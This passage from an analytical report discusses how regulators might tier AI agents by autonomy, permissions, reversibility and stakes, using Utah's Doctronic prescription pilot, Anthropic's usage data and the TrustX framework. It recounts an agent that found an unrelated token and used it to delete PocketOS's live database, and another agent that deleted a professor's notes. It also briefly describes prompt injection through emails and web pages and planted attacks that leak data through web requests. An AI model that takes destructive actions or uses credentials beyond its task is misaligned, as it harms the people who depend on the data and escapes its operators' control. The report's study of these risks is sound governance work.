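Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, issue *autonomy certificates*. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

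A change to the model, the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate, though the body might renew it quickly after a minor change. The proposal is stricter here than N12, where a new model alone doesn't affect the category. It would also require a lot of retesting, since developers replace models often.

A certificate wouldn't show that the certified level is safe. Feng and colleagues themselves consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money alone and a level 4 agent that can do so after a simple approval. This is a serious problem for any scheme that gives an agent a lower risk tier for moving from level 5 to level 4.

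#### Other dimensions, and a proposed limit

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds "agentic profiles" from four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, roughly an agent's power to affect its environment, comes closest to action authority. Authority has an advantage for regulators because an inspector can read permissions from the settings before the agent has affected anything. Generality better distinguishes a prescription system from an office assistant, which may have the same autonomy and a similar number of permissions but a much wider range of tasks.

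Mitchell and colleagues take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that risk rises with autonomy. This seems too broad as a rule for every agent, because an agent that can only call a calculator does little harm however long it runs alone. Feng and colleagues also think the risks of level 5 may exceed the benefits in most cases, but they allow exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that human intervention would worsen the result. A regulator could address the concern more narrowly by forbidding level 5 only for agents with certain powers, such as prescribing or making large payments.

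### Listing what an agent can do

An inspector can describe an agent's authority by starting with four kinds of permission:

- **Read:** open patients' notes, emails or price lists.
- **Write:** change a record, a file or a setting.
- **Transact:** commit someone to something, as by paying, ordering or prescribing.
- **Delegate:** give work to another agent or a person, or pass on access.

Each permission also needs to specify what it applies to and what its limit is. An inspector learns little from "can renew prescriptions", because the drug list in Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes both vitamin E and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The limit may be an amount of money, a number of actions per day or a list of recipients. It should also cover the total across actions, since an agent that may pay up to £100 at a time can spend £1,000 in ten payments.

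Even a careful list of tools can understate what an agent can do, partly because some tools are very general. The example agent in Feng and colleagues' paper has only four tools, which let it operate a computer's interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. Together, they cover most of what an office worker does at a computer. If the user also gives the agent a password, it gains whatever authority the account has.

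Another reason is that effects depend on the order in which an agent uses its tools. An agent with ten tools can use them in 100,000 different five-step sequences if it can repeat tools, which is too many for anyone to inspect. Most are harmless, but an agent that can edit its own settings and send prescriptions might switch off the approval step and then send a prescription without approval. If a list of permissions described the ability to edit settings as "write access to configuration files", neither permission would look alarming.

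An outsider can also exploit an agent's permissions by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent may then carry out the instruction using access that the pharmacy granted for other work.

Inspectors could therefore add a list of forbidden outcomes and have testers try to reach them by any route. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the prescription system. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. A hard stop on an outcome is better evidence than a list of tools because it should work whatever steps lead to that outcome.

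### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides unusually large-scale data on how much freedom people give agents. Anthropic's researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. They also studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where they could follow the work from start to finish. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data instead of a person.

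About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible.

The figures on human involvement are upper bounds. The researchers checked Claude's work and found that it was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message may appear in the data because an agent is sorting it, not because the customer is supervising the agent.

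People were also less involved in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring them harder tasks. Regulators therefore can't assume that people supervise most closely where mistakes are hardest to find.

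Claude also scored actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and the two scores didn't always rise together. Agents that retrieved patients' records on request averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that traded cryptocurrency by themselves averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The scores are only rough comparisons, and Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. Still, the scores suggest that read-only access to sensitive data may deserve a higher risk tier than some permissions to make transactions.

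#### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

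Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It therefore opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and prefers to focus on whether they can monitor and intervene. The company would benefit commercially from that policy, but the argument is reasonable for programming, where users can run the code and undo most mistakes.

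The numbers are weaker evidence that supervision works. When Anthropic examined why users interrupt, only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the same share applied to experienced users, they would be correcting the agent or supplying context in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many mistakes they leave uncorrected. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the start, which could explain part of the difference between them and newer users.

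The pattern may not apply to medicine either. Anthropic acknowledges that in some fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

#### What one company's logs leave out

The sample covers only Anthropic's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and jobs with many steps count more heavily than jobs with few. The researchers saw each customer's tool calls in isolation, so they couldn't judge what a series of actions did together. They also couldn't see any later review in the customer's own systems, or reliably tell real work from tests.

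A regulator would need almost exactly this missing information to set a tier, and the customer has it. Anthropic concludes that tests before release can't fully describe an agent's autonomy, because the model, the product and the user all shape it. This supports classifying deployments, but it also means that the model's developer often can't classify them.

### Utah's three stages

Utah's pilot with Doctronic gives the system more autonomy across its three stages, but most of its authority stays the same. In every stage, it may renew only listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it may not change a treatment.

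The drug list has changed separately. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, mentions that one drug was removed. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left out at first for safety. Adding them would widen the system's authority even if doctors still reviewed every renewal.

The contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs for 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. It lists measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a renewal back. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system must show consistent safety in one stage before it enters the next. The list sets no pass marks, so officials have to judge what counts as consistent.

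Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene. In October, Stevens' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reported on further pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

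#### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered 31% too cautious. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. The system would then approve some prescriptions that it would previously have referred to a doctor, but its autonomy and authority ratings, and any tier based on them, would stay the same.

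Use has been modest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state records showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The system also turns people away when it can't verify their identity or prescription, so the rest weren't necessarily refusals.

Accounts differ on when the first stage ends. The agreement sets the limit at 250 patients, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists nine groups of medicines, so if these are the groups in question, the system would need 2,250 reviews before it could act first. Officials can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the difference.

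The number of cases matters because serious errors may be rare. If the system made one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 cases (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). After another 1,000 cases, that chance would still be 29%. The sampling in the third stage would not help much. If the system issued five dangerous renewals in a month, a random 5% sample would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time, and a 10% sample about 41%.

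These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but the protocol provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in the AI's training. By the third stage, doctors might be sampling the work of a different system from the one they checked in the first. An autonomy certificate would address this by requiring renewal after a change of model.

### Whether approval should lower the tier

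COCIR would let professional oversight lower the risk category, while N81 would set the category before counting such controls. A practical argument for giving oversight some weight is that pharmacies would have less reason to pay for approval if it didn't affect the category. But it is hard to tell a review that stops mistakes from one that only delays them.

The rate at which doctors agree with an agent doesn't show how many of its errors they catch. If 2% of the agent's recommendations were wrong, and doctors questioned 95% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones, they would question about 9% overall, as the doctors in Utah did, and let through one wrong renewal per 1,000 recommendations. If 10% were wrong, and doctors questioned only 30% of those and the same 7% of the right ones, they would still question about 9% overall but let through 70 wrong renewals per 1,000 recommendations.

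Utah's second reviews narrow the range a little. In 97% of the cases the AI recommended for renewal, the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate, and both wanted more information in only about 3%. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun. But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so two careful doctors could both approve a renewal if the AI never recorded the patient's second drug.

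To measure how an AI's recommendation affects reviewers, researchers could give them cases with known errors, show the recommendation to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many errors each group missed. If those who saw a wrong recommendation missed more, the difference would directly measure automation bias. A third group could decide before seeing the recommendation, to test whether deciding first reduces that bias.

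#### The reviewer's legal risk

Reviewers may also go along with an AI because they fear being blamed for overruling it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes two experiments by Bernstein and colleagues on this. In the first, a randomised study in *NEJM AI*, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued:

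| What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Overruling a correct alarm raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points, and information about false alarms more than reversed that increase. In the second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag.

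The participants were judging a doctor rather than checking an AI's work, so the studies don't show how many errors reviewers miss. They do suggest that a reviewer has a legal reason to defer to an AI's warnings, that this reason is weaker when people know how often the warnings are wrong, and that a reviewer is safer making an independent judgement first. Making that judgement first takes more time, though, and a pharmacy buys the agent hoping to save time.

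#### A definition of meaningful review

Utah published draft legislation on 24 November 2026 that deals with much of this problem. It is for the 2027 session and may still change. As Nonalgorithmic explains, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- **Assistive** systems take no clinical action until a licensed professional decides to.
- **Directive** systems act before a professional's review, under an approved written protocol.
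- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

A review is meaningful only if a licensed professional evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and has the power to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes: checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete, letting the output go ahead unless someone objects, and giving the reviewer too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

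Under these rules, Doctronic's system could be assistive only in its first stage. Neither the later review of each renewal nor the monthly sample would count, so in those stages the system would need a special agreement with the state, like the one it has now. The draft is much stricter than COCIR's criterion, under which watching a dashboard could count as oversight. It also covers the pharmacist who approves hundreds of renewals without reading them. That deployment would lose its assistive status even if its software and permissions matched the maker's description.

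The draft also ties liability to control over what a system is permitted to do. If a system acts before review, anyone with the practical ability to configure, constrain or disable it could be liable for malpractice, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A pharmacy that switched off the approval step might therefore share the developer's liability. However, the draft presumes that a clinician who acts on a wrong output met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. This rule is fair to clinicians, but it gives them little reason to look beyond what the system shows them.

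The definition would work for AI agents outside medicine if regulators added two conditions. The approval step should run in a separate system that the agent can't change, so that the agent can't send anything without approval. Regulators should also set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If a careful review takes two minutes, one pharmacist can approve 30 renewals an hour. A pharmacy that gives the same pharmacist 200 an hour leaves 18 seconds for each, and its agent belongs in the tier for deployment C.

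## Reversibility and affected stakes

A pharmacy that lets its agent send prescription renewals without prior review relies on people to correct mistakes afterwards. Reversibility is whether those mistakes can be corrected. The affected stakes include how ill the patient could become if they can't, and whether the patient had agreed to the risk. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for companies, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk and suggests human approval for irreversible actions. To follow that advice, a company has to know in advance which actions are irreversible.

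### Four questions about undoing an action

An assessor can test reversibility by asking four questions about each action an agent may take:

1. Can anyone undo the effect, and how completely?
2. Who can undo it?
3. How soon do they have to act?
4. What does it cost?

The answers are less obvious than they look for some common actions:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | How soon? | At what cost? |
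|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email to the wrong person | Only by sending a correction | The sender | Before the recipient acts on it | Small for a wrong date, large for a secret |
| Leaking a patient's record | No | Nobody | Never | Warning the patient limits the harm but doesn't reverse it |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | Yes, up to the last backup | Whoever controls the backup | Before the backup expires | Downtime and re-entering newer data |
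| Wrongly refusing a benefit | The agency can pay it later | The agency, often after an appeal | Before the rent is due | An appeal, arrears and perhaps debt |
| Making thousands of small trades | An opposite trade cancels each one, at a new price | The trader | Before the price moves | Fees and price changes on every trade |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort AI agents' actions into five classes. R0 actions change nothing. The user can restore the previous state exactly after an R1 action, and can compensate for an R2 action at a limited, known cost. Recovery from an R3 action needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. R4 actions are irreversible.

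An action can be exactly reversed only if someone recorded the previous state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A leaked record fails the third condition even if the company deletes every copy it can find. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also classes actions as irreversible if compensating for them would be prohibitively expensive.

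Researchers disagree about how reversible a sent email is. *Task-State Governance* (2026) holds that an agent can compensate for a mistaken notification by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Each view is right about some emails. A second message can correct the time of an appointment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. An assessor would therefore have to assume the worse case for any agent that may send email, unless the company restricts what the agent can send and to whom.

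Leaks can also come from permissions that look harmless. An agent that only reads web pages can disclose a record by putting it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks, and checked where different rules would have required a person's approval. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required approval before the harmful action in 18 of the 29 successful attacks they could trace. Their own rule, which treats a request to an unapproved outside address as irreversible once the agent has read any data, would have done so in all 29, with nine extra approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All of the improvement came from counting web visits as possible leaks, and the recordings came from a single older model, so the result is better evidence about web access than about the rule in general.

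### Reversing the action and reversing the harm

If the pharmacist cancels a wrong renewal before the patient collects the tablets, that reverses the action and prevents the harm. If the pharmacist cancels it a week after the patient collects them, the records are correct again, but the patient has been taking the wrong drug for a week. Similarly, an agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit in full, with interest, but that does not undo the harm if the family has already lost its home.

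EU law partly recognises the difference between reversing an action and undoing the harm it caused. Article 7 of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, including how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. This rule is crude because it covers even a rash that clears up in a day, but it prevents a company from calling an injury reversible because its software can undo the action. For purely financial losses, an assessor still has to work out what happens to people between the mistake and the correction.

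Undoing an action can also do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other writer's work every time. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit, and left the file alone if both edits affected the same line. In another test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so anyone who compared only those two states would have recorded a perfect recovery.

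### Expected loss and the number of actions

A simple model shows how reversibility combines with error rates and costs:

expected loss per action = p[(1 − r)L + rc]

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if the error stands, r is the chance that someone undoes it in time, and c is the cost of undoing it, including any harm in the meantime. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong (p = 0.01), an error that stands costs 1,000, and undoing it costs 10:

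| | Chance of undoing an error in time | Expected loss per action | Number of actions | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversible | 0.95 | 0.595 | 100,000 | 59,500 |
| Irreversible | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Each irreversible action is about 17 times as costly, but the agent that takes mostly reversible actions does almost six times as much damage because it acts 100 times as often. If somebody undid all its errors in time, its total would fall only to 10,000, the same as for the irreversible actions. To get below that, the company would have to reduce the number of errors, the cost of undoing them or the number of actions.

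A risk tier therefore has to account for volume. Anthropic's researchers judged only 0.8% of agents' tool calls irreversible, so a rule covering only those calls would miss nearly everything agents do. The AI Act's criteria include how widely people use a system, and Canada's government advises departments to review high-volume systems more often. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by contrast, has no dimension for the number of actions. In its example, an agent that handles purchases and payments gets the lowest score for both reversibility and harm through accumulation.

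The value of r depends on whether anyone notices the error, as well as on whether an undo function exists. Suppose users can reverse an action for 48 hours, but the only check is a random 10% sample at the end of a 30-day month. The reviewer can then catch only errors from the last two days, and only a tenth of those:

r = 0.10 × 2/30 ≈ 0.007

With r that low, the expected loss is about 9.93 per action, almost the same as if the action were irreversible.

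The model also helps to show when the AI model inside an agent matters. If two deployments have the same error rate, p, a regulator can compare their risk by permissions, safeguards and volume alone. If their error rates differ, the deployment that looks safer on those factors may cause more harm. Expected loss can also hide the risk of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10, but a regulator might reasonably forbid the first and ignore the second.

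### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gave a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, which is separate from the live system, it found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company that hosted the database. A single command deleted the live data in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. Railway kept the volume's backups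 inside the volume, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup also left the payment service still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database.

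More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records significant data loss. But Railway later recovered the database, according to Tom's Hardware and Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab adds that the command only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, though Crane believed it had destroyed them.

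Railway could undo the deletion but PocketOS couldn't, and at first neither company knew whether recovery would work. Eleven days earlier, a different Railway customer had run the same command by hand and deleted the wrong volume. The customer asked for any available snapshot, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Recovery may have been possible in that case too, but the customer had no right to it. An agent shouldn't get a lower risk tier because another company might be willing to recover the data.

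#### The tier beforehand

ARC puts a coding agent in Tier 2 if it can modify files and needs approval, and in Tier 3 if it is connected to live systems. Crane would probably have described a staging agent in good faith, which points to Tier 2. An assessor who searched the agent's files for tokens and tested what each could do would have chosen Tier 3. Railway also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so the assessor could have rated the deletion as irreversible for PocketOS, and that rating alone is enough for Tier 3 under ARC.

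The higher tier's controls might have helped, since they include validation by an outside party, who could have found the token. Tier 2's controls include a kill switch, which is little use against a single command that finishes in nine seconds.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a smaller incident from November 2026, in which Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them. A file-editing agent like this would also be in ARC's Tier 2 if it needed approval. The PocketOS agent, as its owner understood it, could therefore have been in the same tier as Baude's, although the PocketOS agent could stop rental firms from working and Baude's mainly put one person's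 notes at risk.

### Can anyone know beforehand?

These cases suggest an objection to using reversibility at all, because people find out whether they can undo an action only when they try. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments support this objection. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An undo command for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, worked in ordinary cases but lost part of the record when the user was partway through combining two versions. In both cases, an action with the same name had different outcomes depending on circumstances that a list of tools wouldn't show.

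The ratings are also open to disagreement. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance and agreed with the draft classes for only 75 of them, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. This suggests that the definitions leave considerable room for interpretation, including whether to count every incidental notification as a disclosure. The review doesn't measure agreement between independent assessors, because Sufi is a co-author of the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

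A company can design a deployment to be reversible before the agent acts. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions made through its API were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the same protection to the API without any change to the model or the task, as described in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

| Safeguard | Effect on expected loss | Main weakness |
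|---|---|---|
| Delay before a deletion or message takes effect | Raises r | Someone has to notice the error in time, and delay can itself do harm |
| Backup that the agent can't delete | Raises r | It lacks any data entered since the last copy |
| Cap on total spending | Limits L and the number of payments | It doesn't limit harm to health or privacy |

A delay works better for database deletions than for prescriptions, because a patient who has run out of tablets may come to harm during a 48-hour wait. The pharmacy might instead delay only doubtful renewals or have someone review them sooner.

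Software can also check reversibility before each action. *POLAR* (2026) looks for steps that would reverse a proposed action and rejects the action if it falls below a threshold. *Parallax* (2026) saves the current state before any destructive change, though the paper acknowledges that this may not help with emails or actions in other companies' systems. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy lowers an action's class only if the system has confirmed the copy beforehand. If the system can't confirm it, the action returns to its original, higher class.

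A regulator could give credit for safeguards only after a company has shown that they work. The company would restore test data under realistic conditions, with the agent's permissions unchanged and newer work in the database. To support a recovery rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, it would need 59 successful tests in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). That is easy for a database that software can restore automatically, but disruptive if each test closes a pharmacy for an afternoon. The tests also can't cover circumstances that nobody thought to include, so passing them is good evidence that the agent's actions can be reversed but doesn't guarantee it.

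### The parts of affected stakes

Even a perfect recovery plan doesn't tell a regulator whom a failure would hurt. An assessor can rate the affected stakes in four parts:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm is for each person, from inconvenience to death.
- **Number:** how many people it reaches, including people who never use the agent.
- **Vulnerability:** whether age, illness, poverty or dependence makes them less able to avoid the harm or recover from it.
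- **Consent:** whether they knew about the risk and could refuse it without losing something they need.

Article 7 of the AI Act lists similar criteria: the intensity of the harm, how many people it could affect, whether it falls disproportionately on one group, and whether those people are in a weak position because of their age, knowledge or circumstances. Instead of consent, it uses people's ability to reasonably opt out of the outcome. This is useful because a patient in a village with one pharmacy may have signed a form without having any real choice. N12's scale for the patient's situation combines several of these criteria in one score.

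Canada's rules for automated government decisions also combine reversibility and stakes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposed revision, describes four levels of impact, from "little to no, easily reversible, and brief" to "very high, irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

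More severe harms aren't always harder to reverse. A leaked telephone number may do little harm but be impossible to retrieve, while a wrongly refused disability payment may do great harm even though the government can restore it within weeks. Neither case fits well with descriptions that assume severity and irreversibility rise together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* partly avoids this problem by scoring separate questions, but its instructions have departments choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This is the wrong default for reversibility, because a department that has never tried to reverse its decisions could get a better score than one that has tried and failed. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unrecognised actions as irreversible.

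#### Users and third parties

The people who lost bookings in the PocketOS incident were customers of the company's customers, and they had no say in how a programmer's agent worked. Harm to such third parties arguably deserves extra weight because, unlike the agent's user, they don't choose the agent, benefit from it or control its permissions. The user also doesn't bear their losses, and so has less reason to pay for safeguards.

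But an injury is just as painful for someone who accepted the terms of use, and users can be vulnerable too. If a regulator counted third-party harm double, companies could lower their tier by getting everyone they deal with to click "I agree".

A better rule might count the same injury equally for everyone, but let consent lower the tier only if it is informed, free and given by everyone the agent could seriously affect. PocketOS would get no reduction, because the rental firms' customers hadn't agreed to anything and Crane, who didn't know what the token could do, hadn't given informed consent. An adult who lets an agent reorganise a private photo collection after being warned that it may lose some pictures could qualify.

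### Small losses and simultaneous failures

Assessors will miss some serious harms if they look at only one person or one deployment at a time. If an agent overcharges a million customers by 10p each, it takes £100,000, but each loss is so small that hardly anyone will complain. The charges are easy to refund, yet r may be close to zero because nobody notices them. Assessors should therefore rate the total loss as well as the loss per person, and companies should check totals instead of waiting for complaints.

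Simultaneous failures are harder to deal with. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 pharmacies use agents and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are independent, about ten pharmacies fail in an average week, and 25 or more fail in less than one week in 10,000. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, the average is still ten a week, but all 1,000 pharmacies fail together in about one week in 100 and none fail in the other weeks.

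A shared failure does more harm, though, because recovery often depends on other people having time to help. Neighbouring pharmacies can serve the patients of ten closed pharmacies, but not of 1,000. Doctors can recheck a few hundred prescriptions in a day, but not hundreds of thousands. A shared failure therefore lowers r and raises c for every pharmacy affected. A pharmacy that tested its recovery plan on a quiet afternoon would have overestimated both how fast the plan would work and how likely it was to succeed.

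The shared flaw can be outside the model. Until Railway changed its interface, every customer who deleted a volume through it lacked the 48-hour protection, whichever model their agents used and even if they used no agent. Classifying models would not have revealed this weakness.

ARC rates one agent or system at a time. It gives a group of connected agents the highest tier of any member, but this rule doesn't cover 1,000 separate pharmacies whose agents never communicate. IMDA added systemic and multi-agent risks to its framework in May 2026, but its guidance is for organisations that deploy agents. A single pharmacy can't see how many others depend on the same supplier.

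A regulator could see which deployments share suppliers if companies had to register the model, host and main tools behind each deployment above a certain size. It could then require suppliers to release updates to a few customers first, so that a new flaw would not reach everyone on the same day. Each deployment's assessment could also ask whether the operator, such as a pharmacy, could still recover if all its suppliers' other customers needed help at the same time.

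## Combining the ratings into one tier

After rating an agent's autonomy, action authority, reversibility and affected stakes, an assessor has to combine the ratings into one tier. The three usual methods are to add the ratings and compare the total with a cut-off, to take the highest rating as the tier, or to use *gates*, which are questions where one answer forces a tier regardless of the other ratings. Different methods can turn the same ratings into different tiers.

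### What each rule assumes

Adding assumes that low scores make up for high ones. Suppose an assessor rates agents on twelve scales from 1 to 3. An agent with full authority over transactions and irreversible effects, but the lowest score on everything else, gets:

3 + 3 + (10 × 1) = 16

Suppose the tier is based on the sum of twelve ratings, each from 1 to 3. An agent that can irreversibly spend a company's money might score 3 on two scales and 1 on the other ten, for a total of 16. The possible range is 12 to 36, so this agent looks fairly harmless. An office assistant that scores 2 on seven scales and 1 on five gets 19, which ranks it as riskier. Adding more scales can hide high ratings further, since two 3s and two 1s average 2, but two 3s and ten 1s average only 1.33. A sum also assumes that the scales measure different things. If three of them rise whenever an agent gains access to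 another system, the total counts that access three times.

There is still a respectable case for adding the ratings. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a 2009 post on the project management blog Eight to Late, points out that simple linear scores can outperform intuition, provided their predictions have been checked against actual outcomes. Nobody seems to have done that yet for AI agents.

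Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but it fills the top tier quickly. Twelve scales with three levels allow 3¹² = 531,441 sets of scores, of which one leads to the lowest tier, 4,095 to the middle tier and 527,345 to the top. Real agents don't have random scores, but each scale that a drafter adds can raise an agent's tier and never lower it. If an agent has two top scores, reducing only one of them doesn't change its tier. The rule also misses dangerous combinations. An agent that scores 2 for reading confidential records and 2 for sending email stays in the middle tier, although it can leak the records.

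A gate can cover that combination, for example by assigning the top tier to any agent that can both read patients' records and write to outsiders. But the drafter has to think of the combination in advance, and companies can keep an agent just below a gate's threshold. If payments above £10,000 force the top tier, some companies will set their agents' limit at £9,999 and have them make more payments.

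### The TrustX framework

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, scores an agent on twelve dimensions. A score of 2 lies between these descriptions:

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees the agent in real time |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole organisation |
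| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to carry out transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
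| Control authority | The agent works alone | The agent directs fleets of other agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | No harm through accumulation | Harm can build up across sessions |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or outside routes |

The tier then follows from the scores and from Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy:

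- **Tier 3 (high):** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 can also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
- **Tier 1 (low):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

These rules correct the problem with the agent that scores 16. Its average is low, at 1.33, but either of its 3s is enough to put it in Tier 3. In a similar example from the paper, a decision support system with a total of 17 goes into Tier 3 only because it handles regulated data.

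The average never affects the result. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and one such score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3. TrustX is in effect a highest-score rule with a gate for full autonomy, although the paper presents averaging as a way to separate low-risk from medium-risk agents.

The tier depends heavily on each score. The paper's example transaction agent can make purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, the rubric's score for read-only or advisory agents. Its total of 15 puts it in Tier 2. An action authority score of 3 would add only two points to the total but move the agent to Tier 3.

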